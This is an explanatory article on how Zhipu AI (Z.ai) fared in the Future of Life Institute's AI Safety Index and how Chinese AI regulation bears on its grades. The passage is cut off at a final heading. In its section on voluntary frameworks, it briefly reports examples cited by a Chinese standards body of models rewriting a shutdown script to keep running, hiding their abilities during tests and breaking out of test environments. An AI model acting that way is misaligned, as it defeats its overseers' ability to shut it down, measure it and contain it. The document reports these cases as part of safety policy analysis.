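# Zhipu AI (Z.ai) in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

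## What is the AI Safety Index, and why does it grade a Beijing company?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, publishes it about twice a year. A panel of outside experts gives the grades, which run from A+ to F. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, received a D in December 2024, an F in July 2025, a D in December 2025 and a D- in July 2026. It was the first Chinese company in the index and has appeared in all four editions.

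The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark, works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. The first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), says the aim is to encourage responsible development by promoting transparency, highlighting good practice and pointing out concerns. The idea is that companies have more reason to improve when anyone can compare them with their rivals.

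FLI campaigns on AI as well as grading companies. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Since its December 2025 edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* has considered whether companies endorsed such calls.

### The company

Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu AI in 2019 as a spin-out of Tsinghua University. Its main product is GLM (General Language Model), a family of large language models that dates back to a May 2022 research paper. Since July 2025 the company has released GLM models with open weights under the MIT License, so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machines and alter it, including its safeguards.

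In January 2025 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of US technology to companies on it. That July the company began calling itself Z.ai abroad, though in China it is still Zhipu. Its legal name changed a year later. The company had listed its shares as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and the Hong Kong exchange (HKEX) notice *Change of Company English Name* (2026) dates the new stock name, Z.AI, to 17 July 2026.

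Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), according to The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). It was the first of China's "AI tigers", a handful of prominent start-ups, to go public, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026). Knowledge Atlas' *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026) sets out the board's June proposal for a second listing, in Shanghai. By September the company had raised around US$5 billion more, about nine times what it raised in the Hong Kong offering. About US$2 billion of that came from selling new shares, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

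Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (2026). GLM-5.3 followed in August, and in September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found it the most advanced open-weight model in cybersecurity. GLM-5.4 reached paying subscribers on 23 November. It can read images and has a context window of a million tokens, but Zhipu had not released a full technical description when TechNode published *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A model with three trillion parameters may arrive in December, according to Yicai's news digest *AI进化速递* (2026).

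None of these three releases affected the company's latest grade. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June, about two weeks before GLM-5.2 came out.

### Why FLI chose it

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked companies that it expected to be able to build the most powerful models by 2025. FLI said it included Zhipu AI partly so that the index would represent leading companies globally. The other five were American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned.

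On capability alone, Zhipu AI was the weakest of the six companies. FLI's evidence included scores from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. GLM-4 scored 1234, the lowest of the six flagship models and 66 points below the leader, OpenAI's o1-preview. That gap is small enough that, on the leaderboard's chess-style rating scale, GLM-4 should still win about 41% of its match-ups against o1-preview.

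FLI told reviewers that it would give a small bonus to the two "runner-up firms", x.AI and Zhipu AI, because stronger models carry more risk and their makers should meet a higher standard. It later dropped the bonus for simplicity and wrote that this did not change the ranking. FLI had described the bonus both as a third of a point and as a third of a grade step, or about 0.1. A third of a point would have lifted Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44, past OpenAI's 1.32, so FLI presumably meant a third of a grade step, which would have left Zhipu AI in fourth place.

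DeepSeek, the second Chinese company, joined in July 2025. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI cited its efficient training methods and its growing influence in China. Alibaba Cloud joined that December, when FLI based its selection on the ten best models on the same leaderboard, by then called LMArena. Z.ai qualified under that rule with GLM-4.6, so its place no longer depended on FLI's wish for a global sample. (Meta did not qualify, and FLI kept it in for one more round because of its heavy investment.)

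The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* selects companies based on their leaderboard position as of 11 April 2026, their continued investment in frontier models, and regional representation, meaning at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The French company Mistral joined the index in that edition. Asia would have been represented even without Z.ai, because Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are also on the list.

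| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence up to | Zhipu AI / Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 27 Nov 2024 | 1.11 (D), 4th |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 24 June 2025 | 0.62 (F), 6th |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 8 Nov 2025 | 1.12 (D), 5th |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 3 June 2026 | 0.88 (D-), 5th |

### How the grading works

The index has six domains, each with its own grade. A domain consists of indicators, which are single practices or results, such as whether a company has a whistleblowing policy. In the July 2026 edition the domains were:

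- Risk assessment (6 indicators): does the company test its current flagship model for dangerous capabilities, and does it let outsiders test it too?
- Current harms (9): how does the model do on safety benchmarks, how well do its safeguards hold, and, since 2026, what is the company's record on serious incidents and military use?
- Safety frameworks (4): how good is the company's published policy on which capabilities are too dangerous and what it will do when a model approaches them?
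- Existential safety (4): does the company have plans and research for keeping AI under control once it matches or exceeds human abilities?
- Governance and accountability (4): does the company's legal structure put safety ahead of profit, and can employees safely raise concerns?
- Information sharing (10): what does the company disclose about its models and about incidents, which voluntary pledges has it joined, and how does it engage with regulation?

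FLI staff begin by gathering evidence on every indicator. Most of it is public: model documentation, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and press reports. The staff cannot check what companies write about themselves and have to assume it is true, which FLI acknowledges as a limitation. They also cannot always tell whether a company does little safety work or does more but publishes little about it. This is a larger problem for a company that publishes as little as Z.ai.

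The company survey is meant to fill some of those gaps by letting companies describe practices they have not made public. It had 85 questions in 2024 and 35 in 2026. Z.ai is the only company to have given substantive answers for all four editions. xAI also answered the first three but did not respond in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond that year either. Answering in itself helps a company's grade a little. In 2024 FLI lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey, and since then participation has been an indicator under information sharing.

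The staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets, which list it by company for each indicator. Since December 2025 the sheets have also included notes on Chinese regulation. The sheets go to the review panel, whose members grade only the domains that suit their expertise.

Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain. They do not score the indicators separately, and FLI sets no weights, so one reviewer may care most about outside testing and another about bug bounties. The scale is absolute, so every company could fail. In 2024, an A for risk assessment required a detailed understanding of all the risks, with external verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too thin to gauge the level of risk, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged in the exercise. That year FLI also encouraged reviewers to draw on what they knew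 from elsewhere. The grades are therefore expert judgments, and another panel could read the same sheets differently. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

The rest is arithmetic. FLI converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. In 2024 Zhipu AI's domain scores were 1.55, 1.50, 0.35, 0, 1.18 and 2.17. Their average is 1.125, slightly above the published 1.11. (Meta's published total is also a little low; the other four companies' figures match. The difference changes neither company's letter.)

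Because the domains count equally, the four indicators under existential safety matter as much to the total as the ten under information sharing. Improving one domain by a full letter grade adds only 0.17 to the overall score. Small differences between companies mean very little. For example, Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in July 2026. If three people grade a domain, the minimum in December 2025, one reviewer raising a grade from D to D+ shifts the overall score by more than that.

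### From scores to letters

FLI uses the scale US universities use for grade point averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to a D+ at 1.3, a D at 1.0, a D- at 0.7 and an F at 0. In the notes under the scorecards, FLI calls these values grade boundaries but does not explain which grade a score between two of them receives.

A company almost certainly gets the highest letter grade whose value its overall score reaches. This rule is an inference from the published results, but it fits all thirty overall scores in the four editions. OpenAI's 2.31 in December 2025 earned a C+, which is worth 2.3, while its 2.28 the following July earned a C. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 earned a D-, 0.02 short of a D. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given OpenAI a C+ both times and Alibaba Cloud a D.

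If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter grade, Z.ai's July 2025 score of 0.62 would have been a D- instead of an F. Its July 2026 score of 0.88 would have been a D, the same grade as six months earlier, although the score fell by 0.24 over those six months.

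## What grades has the company received, and what explains them?

The company has never scored above a D overall and has received an F for existential safety every time. Its other grades have changed a good deal, partly because of what the company did or disclosed, but in large part because FLI changed what it asked and counted.

| Edition | Overall | Rank | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
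|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | D (1.11) | 4th of 6 | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.50) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D (1.18) | C (2.17) |
| July 2025 | F (0.62) | 6th of 7 | F (0.35) | D (1.00) | F (0) | F (0) | D+ (1.35) | D (1.00) |
| Dec 2025 | D (1.12) | 5th of 8 | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- |
| July 2026 | D- (0.88) | 5th of 9 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |

The F in July 2025 was a near miss. It lay 0.08 below a D-, and half a grade point more in any one domain would have closed the gap. (Some press reports in December 2025 wrongly gave the company an F for that edition too.)

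The total of Zhipu AI's six domain scores fell by 3.05 points between December 2024 and July 2025, and risk assessment and information sharing accounted for more than three quarters of the drop. Gains in those two domains and in safety frameworks recovered most of the loss in December 2025. In July 2026, the scores for risk assessment, governance and information sharing fell, while the score for current harms rose.

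### Risk assessment

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Zhipu AI had tested its flagship model, GLM-4, for cyber-offence and persuasion, but not for whether it could help with biological weapons, act autonomously or scheme against its overseers. The company also had not tested a version without safety training, which matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. It had no bug bounty for model vulnerabilities.

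The evidence for the two tests is weaker than the table's "yes" entries suggest. FLI's staff cited the GLM-4 technical paper and the company's survey answers. FLI had asked in the survey whether the company consulted leading experts about particular risks. Zhipu AI reported more than 200 hours of consultation on manipulation and less than 200 on cyberattacks, but none on biological weapons, chemical weapons or autonomy. The two "yes" entries match those answers, so they may be based on expert consultations as much as on tests of the model.

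Zhipu AI also told FLI that it forecasts dangerous capabilities before training a model. It named one outside partner for its capability tests, Hangzhou NetEase Literature Technology, which also audited its training data. The reviewers found these efforts less comprehensive than the leaders' work but still gave the company 1.55. Meta got 1.50, although it published details of trials in which people attempted cyberattacks and planned chemical or biological attacks with and without its model's help.

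By July 2025, almost all of the evidence behind Zhipu AI's earlier score was gone. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no dangerous capability evaluations, no outside testing and still no bug bounty, and the score fell to 0.35. Yet FLI still listed the model as GLM-4 and cited the same technical paper, which has about one page on safety.

FLI had changed the evidence it used. It now relied on model cards (the documentation a developer publishes with a model) to assess dangerous capability evaluations, and it had cut its survey by more than half. Zhipu AI had never published much about its tests, so the F is not evidence that the company had stopped testing.

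The return to a D+ in December 2025 has more to do with the company's conduct. The Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai had shared more about its risk assessment, and praised it for letting third-party evaluators publish safety results without censorship. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a higher grade for risk assessment.

The fall back to an F in July 2026 is harder to explain. The six indicators were the same as in December, and the Future of Life Institute gives no specific reason in its summary. The grade may have fallen because the domain covers only a company's current flagship model. Z.ai releases new models every few months, and tests of an old model count for little unless the company publishes similar tests of its successor.

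The reviewers also seem to have graded more strictly. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+, and xAI from a D to a D-. Meta was the only company to improve in this domain, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the newcomer Mistral all got an F. Six reviewers stayed on the panel, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left, and Robert Trager joined. Since not every reviewer grades every domain, even this small change could have affected the result.

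### Current harms

FLI had results for Zhipu AI on only one of its four benchmarks in this domain, which is limited evidence. That benchmark, TrustLLM, tests qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and privacy. In 2024 Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus scored 0.696 on it, the lowest score among the six companies. Anthropic had the highest, 0.757.

Seven months later, a newer GLM-4 model scored 0.64 on an updated version of TrustLLM and tied for first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The result depended almost entirely on fairness, where GLM-4 scored 0.61 and no other model scored above 0.45. With the other companies' average fairness score, GLM-4's total would have been about 0.60, near the bottom. It had the lowest scores on privacy and ethics.

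Despite the TrustLLM result, Zhipu AI's grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D. In 2024 the company told FLI that it watermarked everything its models produced, had five researchers working on better watermarks, and did not train on users' conversations by default. The reviewers praised Zhipu AI and Anthropic as the only companies with that privacy default. FLI found no public documentation of the watermarks. In July 2025 FLI found no watermarks and recorded that Zhipu AI did train on user data by default. The company may have changed its practices, or its first answers may have been wrong.

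The company's release of model weights certainly changed. In 2024 it had released the weights of only a smaller model, GLM-4 9B, but by mid-2025 it had released those of a frontier model, GLM-Z1-32B, without safeguards designed to survive tampering. The reviewers criticised Zhipu AI, Meta and DeepSeek for this. They also acknowledged the advantage that people can run a model on their own machines without sending their data to the company.

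The grade stayed at a D in December 2025, when FLI told Z.ai to improve substantially on safety benchmarks. It rose to a C- in July 2026, the company's best grade in this domain and tied for fourth-highest among the nine companies.

The US companies had troubled records on the two indicators the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had just added, safety incidents and military use. Families had sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they linked to chatbots, and reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". FLI reports that Z.ai denies US allegations that it has military ties. In 2024, FLI had found no information either way.

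The new indicators probably helped Z.ai, but they cannot fully explain its higher grade for current harms. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that area also rose, but DeepSeek's fell from a D+ to a D-. Z.ai's benchmark results may also have improved, since FLI no longer listed them among the problems the company most needed to fix.

### The framework promised in Seoul

Zhipu AI and the other five companies in the first index signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards for high-risk models, and conditions for pausing development if it could not manage the risks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

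When the first index came out, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. Meta had published one by June 2025, and xAI had published a draft. Zhipu AI was the only one of the six companies that had published neither. The reviewers gave it zero for safety frameworks, and FLI's first recommendation to the company was to publish the framework it had promised.

In its 2024 survey, FLI asked whether there was a level of risk or capability at which the company would stop releasing model weights, restrict fine-tuning or start checking customers' identities. Zhipu AI replied "Not convenient to disclose" to all three questions, an answer it gave eight times in the survey. It did describe its overall tolerance for risk. On content security, it aimed for no "leakage" in the most serious category and a rate of 0.02% elsewhere, and it wanted no public reprimands from regulators.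 These look like targets for how much forbidden content gets past a filter, and they could not be used to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

In December 2025 the grade rose to a D-, although Z.ai had still not published a framework. This was apparently because the reviewers had learned of at least part of one, perhaps through the survey. FLI advised Z.ai to "publicize the full safety framework", whereas it advised DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which both got an F, to "establish and publish" one.

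Z.ai kept its D- in July 2026, but by then the Future of Life Institute attributed the rating largely to Chinese regulation. The institute also noted that the company had not published a framework. More than two years had passed since the company signed the pledge, and about 17 months since the deadline.

A company may not keep to a framework it has published. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. But outsiders could see this only because those companies had put their commitments in writing.

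### Existential safety

Zhipu AI's leaders have warned about catastrophic risks more openly than many of their counterparts. In 2024 Tang Jie, the chief scientist, signed a statement from an unofficial diplomatic meeting, warning that such risks "could arrive at any time". Zhang Peng, the chief executive, signed an earlier statement that AI might threaten humanity's existence within our lifetimes, and also gave a speech about the need for research on aligning superintelligent systems with human values.

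Zhipu AI told FLI that it aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human intellectual tasks, but it had published no strategy for controlling such a system. FLI found only one relevant paper by the company in English, on training models with human feedback.

Zhipu AI reported a safety team of 50, about 5% of its technical staff. Of these, 48 worked on content security, one on network security and one on regulatory compliance. If that list is complete, nobody on the team worked mainly on keeping more advanced AI under control.

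The reviewers gave the company zero in both 2024 and July 2025. In July 2025, they acknowledged that its leaders understood the risks but said it produced little concrete research to address them.

In December 2025 Z.ai indicated that it was developing an existential-risk plan and said it was willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. FLI counted this willingness as a step towards external oversight. By July 2026 FLI was more critical of the company's reliance on others, and quoted a description of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The two judgments are compatible, because letting the authorities take charge in an emergency can be sensible but doesn't replace working out how to prevent one.

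In July 2026, FLI credited Z.ai for some proactive safety research built into its products and for measures against threats from models used inside the company, but this was not enough to raise its grade. Standards in this domain are very high. In 2024 an A required strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe, and in July 2026 no company received higher than a D+.

### Governance

In its 2024 survey answers, Zhipu AI reported few internal checks. It had no independent directors, and every board member held a financial stake. Its risk committee consisted of a director, the chief executive and a vice-president. It had no chief risk officer, no internal audit team for risk management and no body that reviewed decisions to release powerful models. It declined to tell FLI whether its leaders could put safety ahead of profit in a critical situation.

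Zhipu AI reported that its board trained for crises, that an outside firm handled whistleblowing, and that current and former staff could raise concerns anonymously. It did not claim to have a comprehensive whistleblower protection policy. The reviewers gave it a D.

The next two changes, up to a D+ in July 2025 and back to a D that December, probably reflect changes in FLI's grading much more than changes at the company. In 2024, FLI counted lobbying against safety regulation under transparency. It moved lobbying to governance in July 2025, then replaced it in December 2025 with a broader indicator on policy engagement under information sharing. Reviewers had marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying but had not criticised Zhipu AI for it, so counting lobbying under governance helped Zhipu AI.

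The other companies' grades fit this explanation well. When the institute removed lobbying from the governance domain, the grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rose there, while those of the other four companies, including Z.ai, fell. It is unlikely that seven companies changed their governance in exactly that pattern within five months.

The four governance indicators stayed the same in July 2026, so a change in indicators doesn't explain the drop from a D to an F. FLI criticized Z.ai for having no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel. It told the company to publish a whistleblower policy, as it had in December, when the grade was still a D. Z.ai had not turned the arrangements it described in 2024 into a public policy.

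DeepSeek and xAI also fell from a D to an F, and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a D-. FLI gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek identical recommendations. This suggests that the reviewers had become less willing to give weak companies the benefit of the doubt, rather than that they had found something new about Z.ai. Z.ai's stock market listing in January may also have affected its grade, since the domain covers whether a company can put safety before profit, but FLI does not mention the listing in its summary.

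### Information sharing and the survey penalty

In 2024 this was Zhipu AI's best domain by far, with 2.17 points, second only to xAI's 2.23. Its other five domains averaged about 0.92, which alone would have given the company a D- overall.

Part of that lead came from a penalty on four of its rivals. Zhipu AI and xAI answered the survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only sent links to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part, so FLI marked all four down. The size of the penalty is unclear. FLI describes it as "one grade step", or about 0.3, in its account of the method, but told reviewers in the grading sheet that it would deduct "one grade point", which would be 1.0.

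The size of the penalty determines whether Zhipu AI would have outranked Anthropic in this domain without it. If FLI deducted a full point, Anthropic's score before the penalty was 2.63, well ahead of Zhipu AI's, but if it deducted a single step, Zhipu AI was already ahead. Zhipu AI would have placed fourth overall in either case, because restoring a full point would have raised Meta's total to at most 0.82, above xAI's 0.75 but below Zhipu AI's 1.11.

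In July 2025 the domain score fell to 1.00, after FLI replaced most of the indicators. FLI dropped its indicator on testimony to policymakers, moved lobbying to the governance domain, and began asking whether companies published the standing instructions they give their models and detailed descriptions of how the models should behave. It still gave Zhipu AI credit for answering the survey.

Z.ai's grade in the domain recovered to a C- in December 2025, when FLI revised the domain again. FLI brought policy engagement into it and added an indicator on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Z.ai had signed but not fulfilled. DeepSeek, which had not answered the survey, rose further, from an F to a C-. The new indicators probably helped both companies.

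Z.ai's grade fell to a D in July 2026, although the indicators had not changed. FLI called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, but Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered the survey, also got a D.

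## What does Chinese law require of the company, and how does the index count it?

Chinese law mainly requires Z.ai to control what its public services produce. The company must screen its training data, test its model's answers, file the service with the regulator, label AI-generated content and report serious incidents. No binding national rule requires it to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to decide in advance when it would stop development, although the index covers both.

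### From training to launch

China has no general AI law. Regulators write rules for particular technologies, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists six areas: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media), generative AI, labelling, ethics and human-like AI services.

The rules that matter most to Z.ai are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which White & Case describes as China's first regulation specific to such services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and are still in force as of December 2026.

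The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public there, so Z.ai can train a model and let its own staff use it without filing anything under these measures. Other laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

Article 7 requires Z.ai to train its models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless the law provides another basis. The details are in a security standard that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

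The 2024 text lists 31 risks in five categories:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as breaches of intellectual property or trade secrets (5)
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation (7)
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services that need high reliability, such as medical advice (2)

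**Testing.** The company, or an outside firm it hires, checks both the training data and the model's answers. The 2024 text sets these minimums:

| Check | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | 95% refused |
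| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

A 90% pass mark may be reasonable for content moderation, but it would be far too low for a test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, because a single correct answer could be enough to help someone make one.

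The standard is only a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2026 grading sheets. A company that fails the standard is therefore likely to fail the assessment required by the Interim Measures.

Z.ai must file both its algorithm and its service. The algorithm filing is required under rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023. It includes a self-assessment and is due within ten working days of launch.

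Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires the service filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators treat public chatbots as such services. In practice, a company submits its security assessment to the local CAC office and waits for clearance before it launches. Zhipu AI's chatbot was in the first group to be cleared, and it opened to the public in August 2023.

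Companies had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had registered another 955 applications through a separate local procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. A business that builds an app on Z.ai's filed model would normally use this procedure. Apps must show users the model's name and its filing or launch number.

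Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible or audible notice that AI made it and hidden metadata in the file that identifies the provider. The accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory.

The labelling rules let a user ask for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. The rules also encourage but do not require watermarks embedded in the content itself, and metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot. Still, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven partly by the labelling rules.

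### After launch

If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires Z.ai to stop the output, remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also protect what users type and run a complaints channel. Separate rules in force since November 2025 give ordinary network operators four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident.

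New rules for AI companions require parental consent for children under 14 and ban virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The rules would affect Z.ai only if it offered such a service.

The Future of Life Institute lists the penalties as fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and, in some cases, criminal liability. The largest fines, under the Personal Information Protection Law, are for misusing personal data, not for skipping a safety test.

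Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They raised some fines and, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes, added a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but it gives developers no new duties.

The Interim Measures regulate services, and it is not obvious that posting a model's weights for anyone to download counts as one. A company that later runs the model as a public chatbot in China has duties under the measures, but someone who runs it privately abroad does not. Axios reported that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, though the measures set no such waiting period.

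### Voluntary frameworks and promises

Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk goes much further than the binding rules. TC260 has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, in 2025 and on 14 September 2026. It drew up the latest version under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework's 2025 version covered the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also called on developers to test regularly whether their models might escape human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework was not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

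TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more specific examples of what could go wrong, including models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself at an accelerating rate. It also notes that people can remove the safeguards from open models and that a developer can't repair every copy, a problem that applies directly to Z.ai.

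At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* cautions that the remark does not show that China's leaders share the international safety community's concerns about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.

In February 2026 CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT had tested four of Zhipu AI's GLM models in July 2025, along with nine models from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine of the 15 medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so they provide little information about GLM in particular.

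In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu AI, also signed safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and research frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the industry restated the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek did not join the second round.

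The Seoul pledge asks for more, because it requires published risk thresholds.

### Where the rules and the index meet

| What the index looks for | Binding rules in China | Guidance and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled output | Required since September 2025 | Watermarks encouraged |
| Protection of user data | Required | Further technical standards |
| Incident reports to government | Required for illegal content and significant cybersecurity incidents | Advice on AI emergencies |
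| Published tests for catastrophic capabilities | None | Calls for regular testing |
| Thresholds for stopping development | None | General principles for grading risks |
| Whistleblowing policy for AI staff | No AI-specific rule | Protection in an expert draft law |
| Plan for controlling advanced AI | None | Preventing loss of control is a stated principle |

Chinese law overlaps with the index mostly on current harms and one part of information sharing, and it covers little of the rest. Even the draft whistleblower law described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* is a proposal by scholars and has no legal force.

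For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) looks for published tests of dangerous capabilities. The security assessment Z.ai has to give the CAC is mainly about content, and the company doesn't have to publish it. For GLM-5, the model graded in July 2026, FLI found no details of any biological or chemical tests. On cyber risk it found only a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai had reported that score to show what the model could do, and FLI did not count it as a risk assessment.

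Local rules do not fill the gap either. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but Z.ai is in Beijing. A Shanghai standard, still a draft when FLI compiled its evidence, lists weapons development, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its detailed testing requirements focus on cyberattacks.

### What the company tells the government

In its 2024 survey answers, Zhipu AI told the Future of Life Institute that it notified the government of large training runs, shared risk assessments before deployment, and reported security breaches and AI incidents. The institute could not verify these answers.

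Two of these claims are easy to believe because they largely match legal duties. A company must submit a security assessment to complete a service filing, and it must report certain incidents. These claims therefore reflect Chinese law more than any special caution at Zhipu AI. The claim that it notifies the government of large training runs is more interesting, since neither the Interim Measures nor the algorithm rules require it to.

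It is also unclear what the government learned. Officials could learn a lot from an assessment that follows the TC260 standard about how a model handles political questions, but almost nothing about whether it can help make a pathogen.

### How the index uses this context

The first edition had no section on Chinese regulation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave both Chinese companies failing grades. It acknowledged that its grades reward companies for governing themselves and publishing what they do, and that Chinese corporate culture puts much less weight on both. It added that China relies less on self-governance because it already regulates advanced AI, while the US and the UK had passed no comparable rules. The institute included this caveat in the report but did not adjust the scores for it.

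For the December 2025 edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) added a section on Chinese regulation to the grading sheets. The section included a general guide to China's regulatory system and a summary for each domain, so that reviewers would not judge Chinese companies by American or British assumptions. The reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, and FLI wrote that rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies on some indicators.

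In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept the section and sorted the Chinese material into five types: binding national rules, binding local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. It also expanded a parallel summary of EU and US rules, and wrote that this summary set no grading thresholds. FLI gave no formula for the Chinese material either. It left reviewers to judge whether companies were more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the US, or to follow drafts and standards not yet in force, which are common in China, and told them the answer was not obvious.

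The reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher on safety frameworks because both had dedicated safety teams. They also gave companies without a published framework a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". FLI separately credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

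No indicator directly measures whether a company has completed its Chinese filings or passed the security assessment, but there is one for signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 2026 reviewers worked from the 2025 version of China's governance framework because they received their grading sheets on 3 June, three months before TC260 published the new version.

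## Do the indicators treat a Chinese company fairly?

The indicators are mostly fair to a Chinese company. Of the 37 in the July 2026 edition, 29 cover things a company could do in any country, and only two concern schemes run by blocs that China doesn't belong to. Disclosure is a bigger difficulty, because reviewers can credit only what they can see and Chinese AI companies publish very little about safety.

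### Public promises and private regulators

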